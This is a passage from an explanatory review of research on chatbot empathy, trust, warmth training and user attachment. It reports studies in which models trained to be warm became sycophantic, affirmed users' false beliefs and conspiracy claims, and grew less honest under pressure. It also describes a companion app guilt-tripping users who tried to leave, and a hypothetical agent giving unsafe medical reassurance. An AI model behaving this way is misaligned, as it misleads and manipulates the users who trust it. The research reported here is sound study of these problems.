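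Cuadra and colleagues conclude that the models' empathy is "hollow" because they sound sorry but do not show understanding or ask questions. The GPT replies scored high for emotional reactions because 89.3% of them contained the words "I'm sorry", and every one of those got full marks. Only 15 Reddit comments contained the phrase, and 11 of them got full marks. GPT-4's stock refusal to help the despairing young man scored 2, while four of its other replies to him, which listed practical steps without saying sorry, scored 1. A user would probably rank the practical replies above the refusal.

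The low scores may also be unreliable. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three small open models reply to posts asking for support. They scored the replies with both the EPITOME classifiers and GPT-5-mini, which followed the instructions originally written for human raters. For interpretations, the classifier's averages ranged from 0.16 to 0.46, which indicates almost no expressed understanding. GPT-5-mini's averages for the same replies were close to perfect, ranging from 1.75 to 1.88.

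People find this quality hard to judge as well. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked three experts to apply four scoring frameworks, including EPITOME, to 200 conversations. They measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Median agreement was 0.76 for explorations, since questions are fairly easy to spot, but 0.29 for interpretations. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts' median rating about as well as the experts agreed with each other, which is some reason to prefer a language model's scores to the classifier's. But Kumar and colleagues did not test GPT-5-mini, and Ha and colleagues did not check its scores against human ones.

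That makes it doubtful that models fail to show understanding, but they do seem to ask few questions. Gueorguieva and colleagues had people label each phrase in replies to 101 Reddit posts by its function. Between 97% and 100% of replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 paraphrased what the user had said, and at most 11% asked a question. None described a similar experience of the writer's own, whereas 17% of replies by paid human writers did, as did 68% of Reddit comments in a second study. EPITOME can count such stories as strong interpretations, so a model could raise its score by inventing one. Some low scores may therefore result from models not making up experiences.

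Telling a model to be empathetic may not fix this. When Ha and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B that it was "an empathetic person", the classifier's score for emotional reactions rose, but its scores for interpretations and explorations fell. When they added a pattern associated with asking questions to the models' internal activity, all three models scored higher on explorations and lower on the other two qualities. In a short reply, a question may take the place of a sentence of sympathy.

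### A well-liked template

Gueorguieva and colleagues found that models' sympathetic replies follow much the same order. A typical reply may open with "I'm sorry to hear that" before it restates the user's situation and says that the feeling is understandable. It then gives advice and information, mixed with more paraphrase, and returns to reassurance. This template fitted 83% to 90% of the models' replies in the first study and 40% of the human ones. In a second study, with GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, it fitted 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of Reddit comments.

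Readers still preferred the models' replies. In the first study, they rated the models' empathy at 4.14 to 4.20 on average, compared with 3.71 for the paid writers, who had a background in psychology. Length does not explain the gap, because the human replies averaged 234 words, as many as GPT-4 Turbo's and far more than those of the other two models. The template may well be a good one, but these readers were not regularly confiding in the same chatbot, and someone who does might notice the pattern.

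Newer models differ a lot in how empathetic they seem. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) compared models in Chinese using Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their wins and losses. For empathetic understanding, Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, scored 1,391 and GPT-5 came last with 831. On the usual chess scale, a player with that lead should win about 96% of the time.

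In one scenario, a user was hiding under the blankets while their parents argued about divorce. Gemini offered "a hug, a tight hug", while Qwen wrote that it could understand the user's helplessness. The study describes Gemini's reply as more natural and closer to a friend's. The reply is also more human-like, since it offers a physical act that Gemini, having no arms, can't perform. A preference for it could therefore reflect its warmth, its human-likeness or both. GPT-5 may do better in English.

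### Chatbots against health professionals

Some of the most widely quoted evidence comes from medicine. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared written replies to real patients' questions or complaints. In 13 of them, raters found at least one chatbot more empathic than the professionals. The other two both concerned dermatology. The review pooled the 13 studies with usable figures (a slightly different 13) and estimated that a ChatGPT reply has a 73% chance of seeming more empathic than a professional's, with an average difference of roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

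The results consistently favour AI across many specialties, and Gueorguieva and colleagues cite another review in which all 19 comparisons did. The size of the effect is much less certain. Individual estimates range from a large advantage for the dermatologists to an advantage about twice that size for ChatGPT. In one early study, raters judged 45% of the chatbot's replies empathic and under 5% of the doctors'. But those doctors were volunteers answering strangers on Reddit, which sets a low standard for comparison.

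Only two of the 15 studies used replies that professionals had written to their own patients with access to those patients' records. In all 15, the raters assessed only text, so nonverbal cues such as nods and pauses could not affect the ratings. The raters were third parties, such as clinicians, students or people standing in for patients, rather than the patients who had asked the questions and would be affected by the answers.

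Fourteen of the studies also measured empathy with unvalidated methods, in most cases a single question. Howick (2025), one of the review's authors, nevertheless describes the assessment tools as "validated" in a popular article, *AI is beating doctors at empathy*. The one study that used a validated scale found the smallest advantage for ChatGPT. This is some reason to suspect that better scales would shrink the other advantages, but one study can't show that they would.

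Reply length probably affects the scores in some of these comparisons. In a study of questions for plastic surgeons, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher than the clinicians' replies, but the difference was not statistically significant for its brief ones. A clinician's short reply may reflect a lack of time rather than a lack of care.

Nearly all the studies also hid which replies came from a machine. Howcroft and colleagues cite an experiment on emotional-support chats in which AI-assisted replies lost their advantage once users learned that AI was involved. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) separates the effect of the text from the effect of the label. Readers gave advice written by a language model higher scores than human advice for cognitive empathy (4.17 against 3.50) and for motivational empathy, which is close to concern (4.28 against 3.93). Labelling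 advice as AI-generated, whether or not it was, reduced its score for emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08. This makes sense if readers think a machine can understand and be helpful but doubt that it feels anything.

Experts are not clearly better raters than these onlookers. Kumar and colleagues found that untrained raters gave higher scores than experts on 18 of 21 questions, and sometimes mistook a dismissive remark for a validating one. But on most of the questions that people seeking support had also used to rate the replies, the untrained raters came closer to those people's views than the experts did. Kumar and colleagues warn that this may be because both the untrained raters and the people seeking support were generous. Asking the person who received a reply seems the best way to find out whether it made them feel understood.

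### Is displayed empathy deceptive or wrong?

None of these ratings would persuade a critic who objects to displayed empathy however good it is. Curry and Cercas Curry (2022), in *Computer says "No"*, make that case. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To empathize, one must identify another's emotion and share it.
2. A conversational agent can do neither.
3. Its empathetic replies therefore feign a human capacity and give users a false sense that their feelings have been recognized as valid or important.
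4. Such replies also aim to change feelings, usually by soothing painful ones and amplifying pleasant ones.
5. Painful emotions are useful, so soothing them can do harm.
6. Whether to soothe or amplify an emotion depends on whether it fits the facts, rests on good reasons, is prudent and is morally acceptable. It also depends on the character of the person who has it.
7. An agent that does not understand the emotion cannot judge these things, and nobody can hold it accountable for its mistakes.
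8. So agents should not try to regulate users' emotions, and displaying empathy is deeply morally problematic.

The first three steps concern deception and steps 4 to 7 concern judgement. Curry and Cercas Curry think the argument about judgement would hold even if a machine could identify emotions accurately. They give the example of an employee who is angry because her boss has passed over the right candidate because of gender. Her anger helps her recognise the injustice and may move her to complain, so an agent that calms her down may leave the injustice in place. Pleasant feelings can be mistaken too, as when someone is proud of a nephew's maths results and does not know that he cheated. A friend would also consider what the person is like, and might encourage anger in someone who never stands up for herself.

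One reply to the deception argument is that many users know they are talking to a machine. Bhat and Long cite research in which people felt "seen" or "understood" by AI, often while knowing it did not understand them. Feeling heard may still help them. Cuadra and colleagues cite an experiment in which talking about emotions had equivalent psychological effects whether participants thought they were confiding in a chatbot or a person. If the benefit does not depend on believing that a human is listening, an agent can provide it without deceiving users about whether it is human.

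Bhat and Long distinguish "emotional plausibility", the illusion that a system understands, from "emotional truth", the user's recognition that it does not feel. In their view, people can know that a system does not feel and still respond to the illusion, so a notice saying "I am an AI" does not remove the problem. They have a point, since a person can know that a spider is harmless and still refuse to pick it up. But a feeling that persists despite accurate knowledge is not a false belief, so calling it misinformation, as they do, seems too strong. It becomes deception when the user draws a false conclusion from it, for example that the agent will worry if they do not come back.

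The judgement argument is stronger, though it doesn't establish everything Curry and Cercas Curry claim. Refusing to display empathy also affects how people feel. Bard's reply to "I was raped" suggests that a chatbot's failed attempt to influence an emotion can matter ethically, although Curry and Cercas Curry call such failures ethically inconsequential. They also concede that validating a user's emotions may help in psychotherapy or education, and it is hard to see why it could not also help when an ordinary chatbot does it.

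"That sounds lonely" acknowledges a feeling, whereas "They do sound selfish" endorses a judgement about the flatmates. The dangers in steps 5 and 6 come mostly from endorsing the judgement, or from telling an angry person to calm down. An agent that has heard one side of the story could instead ask what happened, though chatbots in these studies seldom did. Asking would neither soothe the anger nor feed it, and the agent would not have to pretend to feel anything.

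## Warmth, trust and factual accuracy

A user who feels understood by an agent may also start to believe what it says about medicine or history. That feeling is poor evidence that the agent is right, and training a model to be warm can make it less accurate.

### Trust and reliance

*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to behave well. Trust is justified when a person has good evidence that the agent is dependable on the matter in question. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on an agent's answer or leaving it unchecked, and people can rely on something they distrust. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment with a warm and a neutral chatbot, measured trust with a questionnaire about chatbots in general, and reliance by recording whether participants chose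 the same answer as the chatbot.

Suppose the lonely user from earlier has talked to the agent for weeks and found it kind. The user has high blood pressure, catches a cold and asks whether a decongestant is safe. The agent replies, "Don't worry, that'll be fine. Feel better soon!" This is bad advice because decongestants can raise blood pressure, but the user follows it because the agent has always seemed to care about them.

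That reasoning would have some force with a friend, because a friend who cared would probably look the answer up or admit to not knowing. An agent's kind tone comes from its training and does not show that the answer has been checked. The user was wrong to infer sound facts from its goodwill, which is itself doubtful in a program. Comparing twenty of its medical answers with a pharmacist's and finding them all correct would give the user a much better reason to trust the next one, whatever its tone.

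### Whether human-like features raise trust

Klein's meta-analysis found a small positive effect, but individual experiments have produced mixed results. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment across several countries, with about 1,200 people in the main comparison. Participants sent more messages to a human-like chatbot than to a control version, but the difference was small (a quarter of a standard deviation). The human-like design raised trust among Brazilian participants, who also became more likely to see AI as a friend, but it did not raise trust in every group. The Brazilian result came from an exploratory analysis, and comparing enough groups will probably produce an effect in one of them by chance.

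Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that users trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if it was "ridiculously wrong" (reported in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The chatty style seemed to weaken users' usual assumption that machines lack intuition and judgement. Sundar suggests that an answer to a user's exact question seems tailored. If that explains the trust, friendliness may matter little, since a curt answer can fit the question just as well. Liao and Sundar also found that tools for checking the information could make users more sceptical.

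Studies with weaker designs tend to give more favourable results. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), participants configured a chatbot's personality and trusted automation more after using the chatbot than before. That comparison can't separate the effect of the personality from that of using a chatbot that worked.

Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who used language models for emotional support. Respondents who found the agent more human-like, private or personalised trusted it more, and those who thought it biased trusted it less. The researchers write that these qualities "drive" trust, but they measured everything at one time, and someone who already trusts an agent may rate it as more private for that reason. The survey also covered only active users, so it missed anyone who had stopped using the agent because they distrusted it.

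The survey also found that respondents' ratings of empathy and human-likeness were so closely correlated that the researchers merged them into one measure, so users may not notice distinctions that are important to designers. Trust was linked to use only in some groups. Educated and richer respondents used the agent more if they trusted it. Among older and poorer respondents, use depended on practical benefits, such as being able to talk at any hour, and trust made little difference.

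People can quickly come to rely on a language model's advice. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in which up to 79% of participants followed a model's advice after one 20-minute session, even on decisions that were hard to reverse.

### Disclosing private information

The evidence that people disclose more private information to expressive agents is more consistent. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people disclosed more to chatbots that expressed more emotion. In work by Lee and colleagues, participants disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. People often respond to a confidence by sharing one of their own, and they may do the same with chatbots.

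Cao and colleagues then interviewed 21 adults in the United States who had perceived empathy from a chatbot. They left the word "privacy" out of their advertisement so that participants would not tailor their answers to it. Participants named five parts of empathy: understanding, resonating, caring, expressing and helping. Most thought a chatbot could not resonate with them or care about them, but they still told it more sensitive things than they otherwise would have, because they felt it understood the details of their situation and found it useful.

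The interviews suggest that reminding users that an agent is not human would have a limited effect on what they tell it, since these participants already knew. Interviews cannot show how much more these people disclosed, or how common the pattern is. Some disclosure is also useful, because an agent can't give sensible advice about a decongestant to someone who hasn't mentioned their blood pressure. The risk lies largely in what the company does with the information. Participants asked for safer handling of their data and for control over when a chatbot displays empathy.

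### Training five models to be warmer

Misplaced trust would do less harm if warm agents were as accurate as others. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether they are. The team released a preprint in 2025 and published the study in *Nature* in April 2026, with an extra control and slightly revised figures.

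The researchers collected 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly, containing 3,667 replies. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply to sound like the user's closest and most supportive friend without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. To check that the models had become warmer, they used a small language model to measure how much more probable each reply was after "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

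The rewriting instructions for GPT-4o included showing empathy, offering reassurance, and using informal language and the word "we". They also included validating the user's feelings, which is closer to agreement than a friendly tone is. The study therefore tests a particular combination of warm behaviours.

Both versions of each model answered questions from four tests. Warm training raised the error rate by 4.9 percentage points on TriviaQA (general knowledge), 5.4 on a set of questions about conspiracy theories, 8.4 on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and 8.6 on MedQA (medicine). After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.43 points. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm version of Mistral-Small replied with a suggestion to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and then said that many people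 believe he escaped.

The researchers repeated the questions with a personal remark added, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the remark expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 points when it expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no clear difference.

They also had the user state a wrong answer, for example that the capital of France is London. Both versions then made more errors, and the gap between them was 11 points. In the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) put the gap at 7.6 points when the user stated no belief, so the wrong belief added about 3.4 points. Warm training made the models more sycophantic, but most of the extra errors would have occurred even if the user had stated no belief.

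### The "10 to 30 points" in the abstract

The abstracts of both versions give a much larger figure, a rise in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, but neither version explains how the researchers arrived at that range. A table in the preprint gives the gap for each model with each kind of message, averaged over the four tests. The gaps run from 0.25 points, for Llama-8b on plain questions, to 27.5 points, for Qwen-32b when a sad user stated a wrong belief. About a third of the gaps are at least 10 points, and nearly all of those are for Qwen-32b or Mistral-Small. GPT-4o's largest gap is 8.2 points. The abstract's range therefore seems to describe the worse cases.

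| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 7.43 points | Average rise in errors on plain questions, over all models and tests |
| 11.9 points | Average rise when the user expressed sadness |
| 11 points | Average rise when the user stated a wrong belief |
| 60.3% | Average rise relative to each test's original error rate |
| About 40% | Relative increase in how often models affirmed wrong beliefs |
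| 10 to 30 points | Undefined, but fits the larger gaps for particular models and messages |

Announcing the study, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warm training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". The words "up to" make the claim more accurate, but they reported percentage points as per cent. In the worst case in the preprint's table, Qwen-32b's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, a drop of 27.5 percentage points, or 36%.

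### Other explanations for the errors

Fine-tuning a model to change its style can also damage its general abilities, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested for this with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The warm models scored about as well as the originals, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models, which suggests that their new tolerance for conspiracy theories did not come from safeguards weakened by the training. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877, which left less room for the correct answer. But adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

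In the most informative control, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o to be "cold", using the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. If the conversations or fine-tuning itself had made the warm models less accurate, the cold models should have shown a similar decline.

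Cold training is an imperfect control, because a direct and concise style may help a model answer factual questions. Llama-70b improved after cold training, so the cold style probably accounts for part of the difference between its warm and cold versions. But it cannot explain why the warm versions did worse than the original models.

Finally, the researchers asked for warmth in the system prompt without changing the models' weights. The effect was weaker and less consistent. In the preprint, Qwen-32b lost about 4 points of accuracy on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a wrong belief. Llama-70b gained 4 points on plain questions, and its accuracy barely changed when the user stated a wrong belief.

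### The missing comparison

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues objected in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the study lacked a simpler control, a model trained on the same conversations without rewriting. They added this control for three models with about eight billion weights each, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They trained one version of each model on the original replies in 15,870 shared ChatGPT conversations, and another on the same replies rewritten using Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions for warmth.

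Training on the unaltered replies and training on the warm replies lowered accuracy by about the same amount. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by 7 points on TruthfulQA, 7 on TriviaQA and 5 on MedQA with the unaltered replies, and by about 6, 7 and 5 points with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drops to "distribution shift", meaning that the training material differed from the tests. The models were trained on long conversations and lost some of their skill at short factual questions.

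This is a serious objection, at least for small models. It is less convincing for larger ones, because the cold versions of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o were also trained on shared conversations and lost little or no accuracy. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, which gave their models more opportunity to forget.

Their experiment also provides little evidence about the conditions in which warmth did the most damage. They tested emotional messages, but not on the models trained on conversations. Their test of sycophancy had almost no room to detect a change, because the original models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time. A decisive experiment would be to train large models on unaltered, warm and cold versions of the same replies, then have sad users with false beliefs question all of them.

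Shi and colleagues also criticise the warmth measure based on "My friend said". The measure agreed with people's judgements of which of two replies was more empathetic only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Empathy and warmth are different qualities, though, and Ibrahim and colleagues also had human ratings of warmth.

### Whether a model can be both warm and accurate

Warmth doesn't require false statements. An agent could say, "I'm sorry you're having such a bad week. The Earth is round, though." It is still unclear whether developers can train a model to be both warm and accurate reliably.

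Shi and colleagues trained models on warm replies to 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests. No model then lost more than 3 points on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA. This is encouraging, but the examples came from the training portions of much the same datasets, so the models had practised on similar questions. The models also gained less warmth on a test that scores replies to people seeking counselling. Two improved by about 0.1 and the third got worse, whereas warm training on conversations had raised two of the three by 0.8 or more. Other measures of empathy did favour the warm versions, but accuracy may have survived partly because the models' manner changed less.

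The warm models did score lower on honesty, by 23, 9 and 13 points, in a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. Shi and colleagues also trained versions to be direct about mathematics, firm with users who pushed an opinion, professional about medicine and warm in emotional support. These versions scored 7 to 29 points higher on honesty than the uniformly warm ones, so much of the drop in honesty may come from being warm about everything.

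Their results with system prompts were similar for GPT-4o-mini. An instruction to be warm throughout lowered its TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%, while an instruction to save warmth for emotional content produced its highest score. But a small Llama model told to be warm throughout improved on school mathematics, perhaps because the long prompt led it to work through the problems. Its mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, but its score on medical reasoning halved.

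There is also some evidence that warmth and sycophancy overlap inside a model. Researchers can average a model's internal activity over warm replies, subtract the average over cold ones and treat the result as a "direction" for warmth. Adding that direction to the model's activity while it writes tends to make its replies warmer. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) used this method for warmth and sycophancy, mainly in Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and found that the two directions overlapped. Steering the model away from sycophancy lowered its sycophancy score from 85 to 46 and its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5.

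They then adjusted the calculation so that pushing the model along one direction would not also move it along the other. When they pushed it towards warmth and away from sycophancy, sycophancy fell to 51.5 and warmth recovered to 43, so the adjustment separated the two only partly. Adding warmth alone left sycophancy almost unchanged at 84.5, but it was already so high that it had little room to rise.

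Changing the fine-tuning examples can also improve safety. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained four small models on examples that paired disagreeable users with warm, calming replies. The models became warmer and complied less often with harmful requests, but their general knowledge scores fell slightly.

These results suggest that the trade-off comes from the training data and methods rather than being inherent to warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible sources. People often soften the truth to be kind, so a model trained on human writing may learn the two habits together. Human raters may also reward a pleasant reply over a correct one. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. None of these experiments has yet made a large model much warmer while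 preserving all of its accuracy. Until one does, developers who make an agent friendlier should test it on sad users with mistaken beliefs, because general ability tests revealed almost no problems in the warm models.

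## Attachment, dependence and grief: what users report

Some people talk to an agent mainly for company and may hardly care how accurate its answers are. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites United States surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports 27% for a broader category that includes relationship advice and romantic chats. Some of these users call themselves attached, dependent or addicted. Researchers use the same words but often disagree about what would justify them.

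### What the words mean

Liking an agent means enjoying its company, and a habit is regular use that a person could give up without much trouble. A parasocial bond is a one-sided emotional tie, such as a viewer's fondness for a newsreader who doesn't know the viewer exists. The term fits chatbots imperfectly, because an agent replies and may remember what the user has told it. The bond is one-sided in that the user cares about the agent, while nobody has shown that the agent cares about the user.

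Attachment has a stricter meaning in psychology. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, lists the four functions of an attachment bond in the classic theory. The person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to them as a "safe haven" when upset, uses them as a "secure base" from which to explore, and is distressed by separation. For example, a small child in a playground runs back to her father when she falls, wanders further when she can see him on the bench, and cries if he leaves.

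Emotional dependence means relying on an agent for emotional needs to a degree that harms the user or is hard to stop. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* likewise limits "dependence" to cases of impaired control or functional harm, so seeking comfort from an agent every day does not by itself count.

Addiction has the strictest criteria of these terms. The psychologist Mark Griffiths lists six components of behavioural addiction: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, takes more and more time to have the same effect, causes distress when they stop, conflicts with the rest of their life, and draws them back when they try to cut down. Chatbot addiction has no official diagnosis (*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*), so researchers often borrow the criteria for gaming disorder. The World Health Organization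 defines gaming disorder as impaired control over gaming, giving it priority over other activities, and carrying on despite harm, typically for a year.

| Term | What has to be true of the user | What is not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Enjoys the conversations | Frequent use, which may be for work |
| Habit | Returns regularly but could skip a day easily | Long sessions |
| Parasocial bond | Cares about the agent as if they knew it personally | Saying "please" and "thank you" |
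| Attachment | Seeks it out, turns to it when upset, takes on more because of it, and suffers when separated from it | Affection, or distress on one occasion |
| Emotional dependence | Relies on it for emotional needs, and cannot cut down or is worse off for it | Seeking comfort from it every day |
| Addiction | Has lost control over use and keeps going despite serious harm, for a long time | Using it to cheer up |

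Attachment and dependence can occur separately. A person can be attached to an agent and benefit from it, as most people benefit from attachment to their parents. Someone else might compulsively seek reassurance from whichever chatbot is open without feeling anything for any of them.

### Three users

Suppose a nurse talks to the companion chatbot Mia for an hour every evening. She also plays football, sees her friends, and forgets about Mia when she goes camping. She likes the companion and has a habit of talking to it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or a central role in managing emotions, so the time she spends would not show which of these applies to her.

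A student finds that the chatbot Mia has stopped working for the day. He cries and reloads the app every few minutes. This distress at separation is one of the four signs of attachment. To check for others, a psychologist would ask whether he usually goes to Mia when he is upset and whether having Mia makes him more willing to attempt difficult things, such as a job interview. The psychologist would also ask what else happened that day, because an outage on the evening after a funeral would upset people who normally pay little attention to the app. One bad evening does not show dependence, but repeatedly missing exams when the app was down would be much better evidence of it.

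A van driver has stopped seeing his friends and talks to Mia, a companion chatbot, most nights. His case is the most worrying, but the order of events matters. If he fell out with his friends in spring and downloaded Mia in summer, the chatbot may be a substitute for friendships he had already lost. If he began cancelling plans to talk to Mia, and has tried to cut down and failed, he meets the test for emotional dependence. Whether he is addicted depends on how long this has lasted and how much harm it has done. He might not even be attached to Mia if any other chatbot would suit him as well.

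### Whether the evidence shows attachment or addiction

The psychologist Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues published a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026. According to Dolan, they compared what 12 studies of robots and chatbots had measured with strict psychological definitions. The studies showed that people had formed bonds that mattered to them, but did not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

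One of the 12 papers surveyed students who used Replika. Of these students, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. This is good evidence of companionship, but a person can feel supported by a chatbot without missing it during an outage or becoming bolder because of it.

The review found gaps in the evidence, but it does not show that users are not attached. If researchers never asked users about separation, their study cannot show whether separation would hurt. The 12 studies are also an incomplete selection. The records of the original database search were lost, so the reviewers had to recheck every source, dropping two and adding one. A study outside their set may pass the test.

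Other researchers are comfortable with the word "attachment". Some whose work is reviewed in *Human-AI attachment* call a bond attachment if a person seeks out the AI when upset, is significantly distressed by separation and consistently finds safety or comfort in it. This test is easier to pass than the classic one because it doesn't require the AI to help the person explore. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who also speaks of attachment to AI, told Boles that it is "not problematic per se" and can give people a sense of security that makes them more resilient, which sounds a lot like a secure base.

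Questionnaires can widen the meaning of "attachment" further. The AI Attachment Scale has 15 items, and its developers tested it on 1,259 people. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes its three dimensions as emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and "normative regard", meaning respect or moral consideration for the AI. A user could apparently score high on all three without being distressed by an outage. A high score therefore would not show that the user is attached in the classic sense, though the scale may well measure something important.

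The strict definition of attachment is useful because it keeps researchers from equating every user's fondness for a chatbot with a child's attachment to a parent. But many human friendships would not meet that definition either, so a bond with a chatbot can fall short of attachment without being trivial.

The dispute over addiction has more practical consequences, because the label suggests that a person needs treatment. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept, mainly because they see too little evidence that users suffer serious consequences or are unable to function. By contrast, Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose applying the framework of behavioural addiction to intensive chatbot use. Their viewpoint article draws on emerging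 clinical observations and offers a hypothesis to be tested.

The critics seem right about most of the questionnaire evidence. Using an agent to cheer up after work counts as "mood modification", but so would playing a record. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a survey of 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. With a rate that high, the questionnaire is probably measuring ordinary reliance as well as harm. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* warns against treating its own measure as a diagnosis or as an estimate of how common the problem is.

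### What users write about themselves

People's own accounts can reveal problems that a questionnaire leaves out. An early study by Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 Reddit posts by Replika users. According to the scoping review, they found signs of emotional dependence and several things that might encourage it, including a human-like appearance, a relationship that seemed to go both ways, and Replika's expressions of intense needs and demands. These expressions illustrate the worry that users will feel guilty about neglecting an agent. A user who thinks their Replika will be lonely has a reason to open the app even when they don't enjoy talking to it.

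People choose to post on Reddit, often because something has gone very well or very badly. Their posts can show that an experience occurs and how users make sense of it, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many users had nothing to report.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for addiction from such posts in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. They analysed 334 entries from 14 Reddit forums and described three types. In "Escapist Roleplay", users lose themselves in invented stories; in "Pseudosocial Companion", they treat the chatbot as a friend or partner; and in "Epistemic Rabbit Hole", they endlessly pursue answers. All three types share the "AI Genie", the ability to get exactly what one wants with almost no effort. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) gives two examples, a celebrity in love with the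 user and a book character brought to life.

Only the companion type mainly involves a bond with the agent. A person who stays up until 4 a.m. asking about Roman history may have a serious problem with a chatbot that has no name or personality, and making it less human-like might do little for them. Shen and colleagues also found that users of different types differed on what helped them recover. For example, replacing the chatbot with another activity may work better for people hooked on roleplay.

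The paper presents these accounts as evidence that chatbot addiction is a distinct phenomenon. But the researchers searched for posts using words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", and kept those that described chatbot use in ways that fitted existing definitions of behavioural addiction. The symptoms in the final sample were therefore likely to match those definitions. The posts do provide the examples of harm that critics had asked for, including failed attempts to stop and conflict with other parts of users' lives. They do not show that a clinician would diagnose these people, or that addiction explains their difficulties better than an alternative such as depression.

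Some products may make it harder for users to stop using them. In 2025, Character.AI warned users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared", according to Shen and colleagues.

### What users say to their companions

Nguyen and colleagues examined users' conversations with chatbots rather than forum posts. An earlier survey had recruited 303 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, and 167 of them agreed to donate their chats. After excluding users who had sent only screenshots, as well as transcripts that were entirely fictional roleplay, the researchers had 114 transcripts from 110 people.

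One study distinguishes overreliance, which concerns how a person uses an agent, from relational harm, which concerns what happens as a result. Reliance becomes overreliance when it is compulsive, excludes other people or reduces the user's ability to make their own decisions. Five annotators looked for 14 behaviours relevant to overreliance. At least one appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, but only 9.8% of users' messages contained any. The annotators found visible signs of harm in 12 transcripts (10.5%).

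The gap between 63.2% and 10.5% is the most useful result, because it suggests that the behaviours often occur without obvious harm. A single message could put a transcript in the 63.2% group, so the figure does not show that 63% of companion users are dependent. Nguyen and colleagues treat these behaviours as possible warning signs that matter most when they recur and combine.

Both figures could also be wrong for companion users in general. People with the most painful or embarrassing conversations may have refused to donate them. Harm that a user never mentioned to the agent, such as a failed course, would not appear in the transcript. Among the 63 people whose files had usable dates, the median history covered only two to three hours. A history that short can include a plea for comfort, but it can hardly show that a person has gradually withdrawn from friends.

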